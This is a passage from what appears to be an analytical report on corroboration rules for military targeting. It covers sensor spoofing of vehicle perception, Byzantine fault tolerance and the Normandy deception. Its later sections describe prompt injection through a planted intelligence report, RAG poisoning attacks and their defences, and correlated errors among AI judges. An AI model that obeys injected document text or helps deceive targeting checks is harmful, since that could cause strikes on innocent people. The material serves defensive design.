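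1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.05, the adversary has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If two of three sources must agree, either of the two honest sources can make the mistake he needs, so p rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, and his chance over 20 attempts rises to 87 per cent.

| Rule, with one source fully falsified | One attempt | 8 attempts | 20 attempts | Attempts for a better-than-even chance |
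|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Both of two | 5% | 34% | 64% | 14 |
| Two of three | 9.75% | 56% | 87% | 7 |
| Two of three, and any contradiction stops the attack | 3.75% | 26% | 53% | 19 |
| All three | 0.25% | 2% | 5% | 277 |

The fourth row uses the earlier assumption that a source contradicts a false identification in 60 per cent of cases and is inconclusive in 35 per cent. If a contradiction stops the attack, requiring confirmation from two of three sources is harder to exploit than requiring it from both of two. In the worked example, the system also found more launchers under that rule, 190 against 162. This is a stronger argument for the asymmetric rule than its effect on honest errors.

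These figures assume that the honest sources know nothing about the false one. If cueing raises an analyst's error rate to 20 per cent, as in the earlier example, the adversary is more likely than not to succeed by the fourth attempt. Correlated errors and a careful choice of vehicles would also help him. But repeated attempts with the same truck help less than attempts with different ones, since an analyst who has correctly recognised a farm truck will probably recognise it again.

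Under the two-of-three rule, an adversary who fakes only the radio traffic needs an average of about 10 attempts per success. If each attempt costs 1 unit, that comes to about 10 units, compared with 4 to fake both the radio traffic and the human report. But if the equipment is reusable and each attempt after the first costs 0.1 units, the average cost of a success falls to about 1.9 units. Staff should therefore estimate the cost of setting up a deception separately from the cost of repeating it.

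Repetition also gives the defender a chance to notice the attempts. Each failed attempt leaves a near-miss in the records, in this case radio traffic that indicates a launcher when the imagery does not. Under a rule that requires both radio and imagery, 20 attempts would leave about 19 near-misses. A system that discards unconfirmed targets without keeping a record of them would lose this evidence.

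Near-misses also happen without an adversary. Among the 1,000 flagged trucks in the worked example, ordinary errors would produce about 56 cases in which radio supported a launcher and imagery did not. Of these, 38 would be innocent trucks and 18 would be real launchers that the imagery missed. Another 19 near-misses spread across the theatre might look like normal variation, but they would be obvious in one district with 50 flagged trucks, where staff would expect about 3. Staff should therefore count near-misses by source and by area.

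An alarm set at eight near-misses in such a district would go off by chance less than once in a hundred times. It would limit the adversary to eight attempts and a 34 per cent chance of success. A lower threshold would stop him sooner but cause more false alarms. After an alarm, staff should investigate the source that keeps reporting alone and stop counting it until they have an explanation. However, an adversary might provoke the alarm to have a good source excluded.

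### How many honest sources can outvote the false ones

Computer scientists have studied a stricter version of the problem, in which an adversary controls some of the sources and the others are always right. Their results give the minimum number of sources needed.

For a k-of-n rule, the derivation is short. If an adversary controls m sources, k must be greater than m, or he can satisfy the rule without any help. A real launcher must also pass when all m of his sources deny it, so the remaining n − m must be enough to reach k. Both conditions can hold only if:

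n ≥ 2m + 1

Protecting against one corrupted source therefore requires agreement from two of three sources, and protecting against two requires agreement from three of five. Accidental errors reduce this protection. With the usual 5 per cent error rate per source, a three-of-five rule wrongly identifies an innocent truck as a target in 1.4 per cent of attempts when one source is falsified and 14 per cent when two are.

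Here m is the number of sources the adversary controls, however he gained control of them. If three analysts rely on one database, a single intrusion may make m equal to 3, and the command would then need seven sources in total to outvote the compromised ones.

Detecting a deception takes fewer sources than correcting it. Lee and colleagues prove that a set of sensors can detect twice as many corrupted readings as it can correct. If each of three sensors could establish the truth by itself, two could be false and their disagreement with the third would still reveal the problem, but staff could correct the answer only if no more than one was false. A rule requiring all three sources to agree stops the process at any disagreement, while a two-of-three rule accepts the majority's answer as true.

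The same limit of one half appears in secure state estimation, a branch of control engineering that tries to recover a system's true state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, from sensors that may be under attack. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors give false readings.

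For example, if two of four position sensors put the truck at the farm and the other two put it at a crossroads a kilometre away, an adversary may have falsified either pair. The readings would be identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which pair is false. More generally, a system can withstand s false sensors only if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2s of them are removed.

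That condition is stricter than it sounds because sensors differ in what they can measure. A force may have five sensors that can locate a truck, which is enough to outvote two false positions. But if only two of its sensors can tell a launcher from a crane, a single false identification produces a tie.

Shoukry and Tabuada place no limit on how the adversary alters the readings, but they rely on four assumptions that a targeting staff cannot make: the defender knows how the system moves, the untouched sensors are exactly right, the adversary always attacks the same set of sensors, and the defender knows an upper limit on how many sensors are under attack.

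Later work has extended the result to more realistic systems, but the limit remains. The algorithm in *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) requires more than twice as many sensors as are compromised. In *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements*, Gootzen and Chong (2026) designed an estimator for power grids that works as long as fewer than half the sensors are under attack.

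With noise, the result is better for position estimates than for identification. Lee and colleagues show that an adversary can hide a small falsification within ordinary measurement noise, but the resulting error in the estimate is also small. A truck's position can be slightly wrong without much harm, but its identification as a launcher is either right or wrong, so a small amount of false evidence may be enough to reverse it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) makes a similar point about safety systems, whose guarantees can fail abruptly even when the estimates behind them worsen gradually.

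A network needs still more honest participants when several headquarters receive reports and pass them on. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this case with a story about generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors, and the loyal ones must all follow the same plan.

Suppose a commander tells one lieutenant to attack, and a second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander gave two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. If there is a third lieutenant, the first can compare three accounts of the order and follow the majority. Lamport and colleagues proved that withstanding m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

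| Aim | Participants needed with m corrupted | With 1 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a disagreement | m + 1 | 2 |
| Outvote the corrupted sources at one trusted headquarters | 2m + 1 | 3 |
| Keep several headquarters in agreement when messages are unsigned | 3m + 1 | 4 |

Unforgeable signatures remove the need for 3m + 1 generals to tolerate m traitors. A lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order, and a commander who signs two different orders exposes himself as a traitor. This is a good reason to have each sensor in a military network sign its reports, so that nobody can alter them undetected on the way.

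If an adversary deceives a radar with a decoy, though, the radar's report of a launcher that isn't there will still be properly signed. Lamport and colleagues warned that their methods only guarantee that every computer uses the same input value, which may be meaningless if the input device is faulty. They therefore recommended several radars as well as several processing sites for missile defence.

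### Experiments on deceiving vehicle sensors

Most public experiments on deceiving combined sensors involve self-driving cars, which use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Computers combine the data from these sensors into one estimate of what is present and where, a process called sensor fusion.

There is little evidence on how well a second sensor protects against deception. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, drones and ground robots, and traced how an error at one sensor would have to pass through the rest of the system before the vehicle braked, swerved or hit something. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system that used sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception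 and found that most dealt with a single type of sensor.

Zhang and colleagues consider fusion a serious obstacle to single-sensor attacks. If an attacker removes an object from the lidar data, for example, the camera may still detect it. But they stress that fusion provides no certified protection. In their analysis, many attacks affect the vehicle's decisions only if the falsified sensor "dominates" the fused result.

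Some experiments have met that condition. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes how Hallyburton and colleagues falsified only the lidar channel and defeated all eight detection algorithms they tested, including those that combined lidar with a camera. Zhang and colleagues cite another experiment in which Shen and colleagues falsified only satellite positioning. The vehicle's estimated position drifted far enough to take it off the road, even though the system also used lidar and motion sensors. In both experiments, attacking a system with several sensors took only the effort of falsifying one.

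Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five fusion models, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance, on recorded driving data. They simulated eight kinds of attack on the camera and three on the radar, corrupting only one sensor at a time. Even moderate corruption of the camera images severely degraded the models' performance, while corrupting the radar data had much less effect, especially on object detection.

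Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the design of the models, which rely heavily on detailed camera images and filter the sparse radar data before using it. Accurate radar data therefore did little to correct false camera data. The study is good evidence about which sensor determines the models' output. However, the attacks were designed only to make the models perform worse, not to make them report a chosen object, so the study does not show how easily an adversary could make a particular truck look like a launcher.

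The dominant sensor is sometimes lidar rather than the camera. *LiteFusion* (2025) criticises detectors that combine cameras and lidar for relying too much on lidar. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, examined about 400,000 objects in three driving datasets and found that the balance between sensors changes with the object, its distance and its direction. A traffic cone was nearly six times as likely as a truck to be detected by the camera alone, and lidar mattered more for objects behind the vehicle than for those in front. They also point out that learned weights, which nobody can audit, determine how much the system relies on each sensor.

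Treating a fused answer as corroboration is a serious problem because the model may be relying on a single source. If it relies on radio traffic to identify trucks near woodland, an attack there costs 1 unit, and the auditor would have no way of knowing. A corroboration rule should therefore count each source's findings separately before any model combines them.

An adversary may also falsify several channels at once. In 2021 Cao, Wang and colleagues used a single physical object to mislead both a camera and a lidar, and the fusion systems they tested failed to detect it. Zhu, Miao and colleagues later used one object against camera, lidar and radar. As with the change to the shared database, one action affected several sources, so adding up the effort needed to deceive each sensor separately would have overestimated what these attacks required.

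In the most recent work, *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) altered 400 recorded street scenes so that the camera image and the lidar data both contained the same non-existent car or pedestrian. The detection system accepted the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5 per cent. It accepted 176 of the 200 false cars, with an average confidence score of 0.75, and 166 of the 200 false pedestrians, with an average of 0.56. A detection needed a score above 0.5 to count.

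Khan and Hasan simulated a successful deception by editing the data, and assumed that an attacker could produce the same result on a road. They built none of the equipment that a real attack would need. The simulation left out sunlight, reflections, sensor noise, the car's movement and the difficulty of keeping two false signals aligned within about a tenth of a second. The 85.5 per cent is therefore the chance that the software accepts two false signals that arrive intact, not the chance that an attack would work.

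They also did not test what happens when only one channel is false. Their system's main detector, PointPillars, was originally designed for lidar alone, so the false lidar data might have been enough on their own. The experiment shows that the system did not reject false data that agreed across both channels, which is unsurprising if the data look like those from a real object. It does not measure how much protection the second sensor offered.

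### How far the results carry over to military sensors

Military sensors differ from a car's in ways that favour the defender. A car's sensors are all on the car, so one attacker beside the road can reach them all, but the evidence about the truck comes from a satellite's radar image, a ground station's radio intercept and a person's report. A car also has to react within a second or so, whereas a targeting staff can usually ask for another look.

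It is hard to sustain a deception over time. Zhang and colleagues note that many attacks on vehicles must work in every frame over a period, and that keeping up a false prediction for six frames is substantially harder than causing one. A single satellite pass is like a single frame. Requiring several minutes of continuous video, or a second pass from a different angle, could make deception harder without adding a new type of source.

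Other differences favour the adversary. The researchers usually worked with limited equipment against a vehicle they didn't own, while a state at war may control the ground, the truck and the people around it. It can prepare for months and place real objects where it expects the other side to look. It may also have captured some of the sensors. But it often cannot see how the targeting software responded, which the researchers always could.

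*SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) is probably the closest public work to military surveillance. It simulated false radar tracks in a drone-monitoring system that is also designed to collect position broadcasts from cooperative aircraft and signals from mobile-phone equipment on board. If the radar shows an aircraft and no broadcast supports it, the system is meant to warn the operator.

That check is sensible in civilian airspace. In war, a hostile drone would not broadcast its position, so it would produce the same warning as a false track.

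A military risk estimate should not use the percentages from the vehicle experiments. The failure modes are more likely to apply to military systems, because they result from how the vehicle systems combined evidence. Any system that lets one sensor dominate can be wrong when that sensor gives a false reading, and a physical object can deceive any set of sensors that observe it.

### The deception before the Normandy landings

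The Allied deception of 1944 is evidence that a capable state can feed false information through several intelligence channels at once. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies invented a large army group in south-east England, supposedly under General George Patton, to make German commanders believe that the main attack would come at Calais. The false story reached the Germans through intercepted radio traffic, reports from agents and aerial reconnaissance. On the night of the landings, German radar also showed fleets that did not exist.

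After the Normandy landings began, the German command still expected a second, larger attack and kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Requiring two or even three types of source to agree would not have protected it, because the Allies had supplied all of them with the same false story.

Reports from spies were the weakest part of the German evidence. MI5, the British security service, controlled Germany's spy network in Britain. MI5's best-known double agent, the Spaniard Juan Pujol, sent the Germans reports from 27 fictitious informants. Three days after the landings, he told them that Normandy was a diversion. An analyst in Berlin who counted informants would have seen wide agreement among reports that all came from the same office in London.

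Roger Hesketh, who worked on the deception and later wrote its official history, gave most of the credit to one channel, the double agents. German aircraft photographed little of southern England, and many German commanders already thought Calais was the obvious place to land because the crossing is shortest there. They might have been much harder to convince if the story had contradicted what they expected. The story also concerned the plans of whole armies, which are harder to observe directly than a truck.

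The Allies were also reading German coded messages, an advantage most adversaries lack, so they could see which parts of the story the Germans believed and adjust the rest. An adversary trying to deceive a targeting agent would gain a similar advantage from access to its outputs, which is a reason to protect the list of proposed targets as carefully as the sensors.

The deception took a lot of resources, but much of the work came early. MI5 had spent years building up its double agents, partly by letting them send true information. Once the Germans trusted them, sending another false report took very little effort. A command that faces a state should therefore assume that its opponent may already have set up the deception, and should base its estimate on the resources needed to use it once more. In 1944, one agent whom the British had not found would have helped the Germans more than another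 27 informants.

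## Applying the rule when an AI agent reads the evidence

The earlier calculations assumed that an adversary would usually have to falsify the radio traffic, the human report and the imagery separately. In a targeting agent, a single language model may read all three and describe them to the staff. An error in that model can distort its reading of all three, and a rule that counts the agent's findings will then count the same error three times.

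### How the agent becomes a common cause

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it must assess as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an adversary exploits this weakness by adding text to a document so that the model treats that text as an instruction instead of evidence. The adversary does not need access to the system, only a way to get the document to it.

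Suppose the false human report about the farm contains such a passage. A model that follows it may then describe the radio traffic and the imagery as showing a launcher, whatever they actually show. In the earlier example, falsifying all three sources separately took 9 units, while planting the human report took only 3. If one model reads all three sources together, planting that report may be enough to defeat even the rule that all three must agree.

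A false document can also change how a model interprets other evidence, even if the document contains no instructions. A model that has just read about a missile unit arriving at the farm may interpret an ambiguous radar image as a launcher. Cueing a drone operator creates the same problem, but staff can avoid it by withholding the cue, which they cannot do when the model already has both items in its input.

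Truthful evidence can also mislead AI agents. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that drew on one shared feed accepted a rumour more than half of the time, whether the agents voted or a reviewing model with access to the original material decided. If agents pass summaries to one another, a connection that one agent only inferred can be reported back as an established fact.

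### Copies that look like confirmations

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how much repetition alone sways a model. They made up false claims about invented people, so the models could not know the answers, and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies from different outlets | The same copies, with a note that they are one source |
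|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two small models, treated copies as confirmation, and the note had almost no effect on their answers. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, so it was responding to the number of names, which an adversary can easily invent. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks much better, but with the note it also rejected every true claim. The note seems to have worked as a warning, since a model that was counting sources would have treated three copies like one report.

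A model may be able to recognise that two documents share a source and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers, because one clinical trial often produces several. For each of three treatments, they asked GPT-5.5 which of two new papers came from an independent trial, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they asked it in separate sessions to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration five times out of five. In two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial cut this error from four times in five to none. These are few cases, but they show why testing whether an agent can recognise circular reporting is not enough.

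Newer models can follow an instruction to count each source once, but that instruction may be wrong for the evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models with six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time. The prompt also gave the strength of the correlation between errors within a source, so the researchers could compare every answer with the exact probability.

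Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the instruction in all 744 cases in which the reports' errors were independent. Their answers went from almost exactly right without the instruction to typically off by about 21 percentage points with it, because they had discarded four useful reports. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports are copies.

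A corroboration rule should usually accept that loss, since one decoy can make every report from the same source wrong. The instruction's effect also varied by model, which is more awkward for a command. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 of the 744 cases, yet its answers improved slightly. Staff would therefore have to test the instruction again whenever the model changed. According to Klare, the Pentagon merged Anthropic's Claude with Maven in late 2024, but by May 2026 it had barred the company and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

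### Moving the count outside the model

In a safer design, the model only reads the evidence, and ordinary software counts the independent confirmations. Each item of evidence has a signed provenance record that names the original sensor or witness, the time, and every step since. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) offers a test that software can apply to these records. The test traces each item back to its root sources and treats two items as independent only if both have an accepted root and they share no root.

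Under this test, a daily summary based on the 02:10 satellite image cannot corroborate that image, even if the summary also draws on radio traffic. An item with no recorded root cannot corroborate any other item. The test therefore keeps the agent from counting its own summaries as new sources.

Comparing the wording of reports is a poor way to tell whether they share a source. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 versions reworded by three AI models. A test that compared names and other details caught 91 per cent of one model's rewrites, but only 17 per cent of real news articles that shared a source, because journalists usually add their own details. Bara (2026) proved in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method that uses only the reports can always tell whether they are independent, since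 two identical reports may come from one observation or from two.

Signed records do not cover what happened before the first signature. If one villager misled two informants, the records show two original sources instead of one. Two liars who agree on a story beforehand also pass as independent sources, and Metales and colleagues list such collusion as an unsolved problem.

Next, the software has the model read each item in a new session containing only that item and a neutral question, such as "What kind of vehicle is at these coordinates?" The model should not be able to send messages, change records or open other files during this step. An instruction injected into one document can then corrupt only the reading of that document, and a false report cannot influence how the model reads the radar image.

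Isolation can keep a reader from understanding evidence that makes sense only in combination with other evidence. An intercepted message about "the delivery at the mill" may mean nothing to a reader without a map. Staff could give every reader the same approved background, but then all the readers would depend on material that an intruder might alter. Isolation also doesn't prevent mistakes that the model makes in every session.

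Each reader should answer on a fixed form. For the truck, the form might allow "supports", "contradicts" or "inconclusive", with the time of the observation and an exact quotation from the source. Free text is dangerous at this stage because a corrupted reading could pass the injected instruction to the next model that reads it. Software can reject any answer that does not fit the form and check that the quotation appears in the source.

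Krishna and colleagues checked their models' answers in this way. All 550 of GPT-5.5's answers passed, but only 395 of the 550 from the smaller Llama 3.1 did. A targeting system should record a rejected answer as inconclusive. Even with the form, a reader can quote a sentence accurately but misunderstand it. Because the quotation is free text, only software and people should see it.

Ordinary software then applies the k-of-n rule to the forms and the provenance records, so no wording in a document can change the threshold. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) tested this kind of count on software for robots that work alongside people. In 2,400 constructed cases, the parts that assessed language, geometry and risk all supported the same wrong action with high confidence. Geometry and risk relied on the same description of the scene, so the software counted only two of the three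 separate lines of evidence the rule required and asked for confirmation. With the count switched off, it accepted the wrong action in all 2,400 cases.

When the researchers relabelled the same answers as three separate lines of evidence, the wrong action passed. Counting lines of evidence is therefore reliable only if the labels are correct, so staff need the independence audit described earlier.

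The software should by default count all items of unknown origin as one source, so that an adversary gains nothing by sending extra copies of a false report. Metales and colleagues simulated a rule that accepted a claim once two apparently separate sources had reported it. The adversary sent one false report and ten copies, and the software had an 8 per cent chance of failing to recognise each copy as a copy. The chance of missing at least one was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent, and the rule accepted 57 per cent of the false claims. With 30 copies, the chance would be 92 per cent.

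The last step is to search for contradictions. An agent that looks only for evidence of a launcher will tend to find some. It should run a separate search for evidence that the truck belongs to a farm, such as hay on the back, a vehicle registration or the same truck in last month's images. The software should pass on any contradiction unaltered. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) observes that a model optimised for coherence can obscure a real conflict with vague language. It proposes a gate that blocks any summary without adequate support in the sources and reports the conflicting positions instead.

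This search gives the adversary another way to protect a real launcher. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists an attack in which one planted document makes a system refuse to answer a question, and another in which a planted document calls the correct answer outdated. The earlier test for a credible contradiction therefore also applies here, and a document that calls the launcher report outdated should count only if it rests on a later observation.

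### Isolated readings and one poisoned document

Isolated reading comes from work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives a language model the best matches to answer from. An adversary poisons such a system by planting a document that the search will find. PoisonedRAG, a 2024 paper on an early attack of this kind, reported 97 per cent success with five planted documents per question.

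*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question once for each document or small group of documents, using only that text, and software combines the answers. If the answers come from a fixed list, the software can take the most common one.

In such a vote, an adversary who poisons m documents can add at most m votes for a wrong answer. So he cannot change the result if the leading answer among the clean readings is ahead of the next by more than m votes. This guarantee holds whatever he writes in those documents, even if he knows exactly how the defence works.

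Suppose the truck is a farm truck, and the agent finds five documents about it, one of them poisoned to make the model answer "launcher". The table shows what can happen.

| Four clean readings | Lead for "farm truck" | Final vote, farm truck to launcher | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four say farm truck | 4 | 4 to 1 | Yes |
| Three say farm truck, one says launcher | 2 | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| Two say farm truck, one says launcher, one is inconclusive | 1 | 2 to 2 | No |
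| One says farm truck, three are inconclusive | 1 | 1 to 1 | No |

If the model had read all five documents together, the poisoned one might have decided the answer in every row. When the model reads each document separately, the poisoned one changes the result only when few of the clean documents give an answer or they disagree. The vote preserves the answer that the clean documents support, which may still be wrong.

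A corroboration rule can require more than a simple lead. If it requires three of the five readings to identify a launcher, the poisoned document causes a false identification only when the model also mistakes the truck for a launcher in at least two of the other four sources. With a 5 per cent error rate and independent errors, that happens in 1.4 per cent of cases, as calculated earlier for one falsified source in five. But the same model does all the reading, so its errors may not be independent. If 3 of those 5 percentage points come from a blind spot that affects every reading of the same truck, the figure rises to about 3.2 per cent.

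In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, the system read ten documents, one of them malicious. The defence guaranteed correct answers to 69 to 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions against any attack using one document. For open questions from the same collection, it guaranteed at most 38 per cent, although the system answered 71 per cent correctly when nobody attacked it. Open answers are harder to combine because software treats "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" as different answers, which is another reason to use fixed forms. In tests with actual attacks, prompt injection succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time against undefended systems, while no attack succeeded more than 15 per cent of the time against defended ones. Defended systems took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

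Later defences try to avoid running the model so many times. Tan and colleagues convert combinations of documents into points in a mathematical space and look for the smallest region that contains more than half of them. In one test with 20 per cent of the retrieved documents poisoned, attacks succeeded 1 per cent of the time and the system answered 71 per cent of questions correctly. For K documents, ε of them poisoned, in combinations of n, the guarantee requires:

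C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Five documents form ten pairs. One poisoned document leaves six clean pairs, which is enough, but two leave only three. The faster pairwise method therefore tolerates fewer poisoned documents than a plain vote among five isolated readings, which can withstand two if the three clean readings agree.

The attacks have also improved. In *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), the planted documents read like normal prose. One planted document per question produced the attacker's answer 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent for PoisonedRAG under the same conditions. A combination of defences that included isolated reading reduced Qian's figure to 25.6 per cent but made the system six times slower. The strongest combination reduced it to 21.3 per cent, which is still far too high for a targeting system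 that relies on documents alone.

All the guarantees depend on some form of honest majority. *RAGSentinel* (2026) states this assumption, and Tan and colleagues defend it by arguing that poisoning a large share of a collection would take too many resources. That is plausible for an encyclopaedia topic such as the highest mountain, which thousands of people have written about, but much less so for a farm near the front line, which may appear in only a handful of documents. An adversary who controls the area could write most of them.

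Defences that look for suspicious clusters of documents can miss small attacks and reject honest evidence. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that its method is less effective when the search returns only a few poisoned documents, and that it may discard honest documents that closely resemble one another. Five accurate reports of the same launcher might therefore be mistaken for a coordinated deception.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) notes that voting guarantees apply to systems that make one decision, but a search normally returns several documents. Restricting the search to the single best match can badly hurt accuracy. For a targeting agent, this is a reason to vote on one narrow proposition, such as whether the truck is a launcher, rather than on which documents should reach the staff.

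### Whether a second model is a second source

A command might have two different models read the evidence and then treat their agreement as confirmation. Bara objects that "another agent is not another observation". If both models read the same radar report, their agreement still rests on one observation. A second observation requires a sensor or a witness to observe the truck again.

A second reader can catch only some reading mistakes. Bara had a language-model agent extract evidence from documents repeatedly, then combined the results as if they were independent. The calculated range contained the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32 reports drawn from the same evidence, because the range had become too narrow. The errors in repeated readings had a correlation of about 0.72, so by the formula for averages given earlier, 32 such readings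 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

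Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A second model that checks the first model's reading of a radar report may therefore approve a mistake it would have made itself.

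Studies in 2026 have put numbers on how little a panel of models adds:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another. Their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, where independent voters would almost never have been wrong.
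- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4 independent judges.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model managed 90.5.

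People disagree on many of Kohli's questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. None of the three studies used intelligence reports, but their results agree across very different tasks. In Kohli's tests, established methods of improving the voting recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

In the truck example, two models that each have a 5 per cent error rate, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, would both misread about 23 of the 800 innocent trucks. One model alone would misread 40, and two independent readers would both misread 2. The second model is worth running, but it is a much weaker check than a second source. It may add nothing against a falsified report, since both models can read the false report perfectly.

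Staff can get more from a second reader by choosing one that is unlike the first. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small, openly available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. A dissimilar model is therefore more useful for flagging doubtful identifications than as an equal vote. A command could pause an identification when that model disagrees, but not count its agreement towards k.

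### The human approver

The same distinction applies to the officer who approves the strike. If she sees only the agent's summary, she has not observed the truck or read the original reports, so her approval adds very little evidence that the truck is a launcher.

Public concern about AI targeting has centred on this weakness. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. The hurried analyst in Airwars' fictional account skips some of the evidence on his screen.

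Defenders of human review can fairly reply that this describes a badly equipped reviewer. A person with access to the raw data, and time to use it, may be a better check than a second model because she may make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range compares people with one another, not with models, so it is only indirect evidence that a person would catch a model's errors.

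She may also know something that is not in the system, like the intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target. Most usefully, she can get a new observation, as NORAD's officers did in 1979 when they contacted their sensor sites. She could, for example, use a drone to view the truck from another side.

Access to raw data is not enough. In a study of 600 documents, Qian found that people flagged the fluent planted documents far less often than the clumsy ones from earlier attacks, and at a rate not statistically significantly different from that for genuine documents. A reviewer who reads a false report carefully may find nothing wrong with it, so she also needs its provenance record and a way to question whoever filed it.

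Like the drone operators in the cueing test, the human reviewer should record her own answer before she sees the agent's. She must also be able to understand the material, which may require a translator, and have the authority to stop the strike.

A command can write this into the rule by treating the approver as a reader of existing evidence unless the log shows otherwise. The log would record which original items she opened, what she concluded before seeing the agent's answer, and whether she obtained any new observation. Only a new observation with its own root in the provenance record would count towards the required number of sources.

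## Setting time limits and deciding what happens without confirmation

A reviewer who sends a drone to look at a truck from another side needs time, and if the truck is a launcher, its crew may drive away before the drone arrives. A confirmation rule therefore has to state how long staff may wait for a second source and what they must do if it provides no information in that time.

The consequences of waiting depend on the kind of target. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which staff find and study a target days or weeks before an attack, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that emerge during operations. Targets of either kind can be time-sensitive, meaning the chance to attack them will soon pass.

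A planned strike on a fixed site usually leaves plenty of time for checking. If the enemy keeps missiles in a barn for 30 days on average, the chance that they move them during a six-hour check is less than 1 per cent. There is almost no time to check during an incoming attack. A drone 30 kilometres away, flying at 180 kilometres an hour, would hit in ten minutes, before a 15-minute check had finished. The truck falls between these cases.

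### Where the minutes go

Suppose the rule requires radio traffic and drone video to agree. Checking the truck with a drone has five stages:

| Stage | Minutes, drone called from elsewhere | Minutes, drone assigned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking: finding a free drone and getting permission to divert it | 4 | 0 |
| Collecting: flying to the farm and filming the truck | 7 | 1 |
| Processing: reading the video | 1 | 1 |
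| Comparing: making sure both sources concern the same truck | 1 | 1 |
| Deciding | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 5 |

Tasking a sensor to confirm a target may take much longer in a large war. A digitally connected force can detect hundreds of possible targets by their radio and radar signals, and Tollast and colleagues expect heavy competition for the sensors needed to confirm them. Satellite data often arrives too late. Because of this delay, intelligence staff in Ukraine found intercepted signals critical for locating moving targets.

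### What waiting costs

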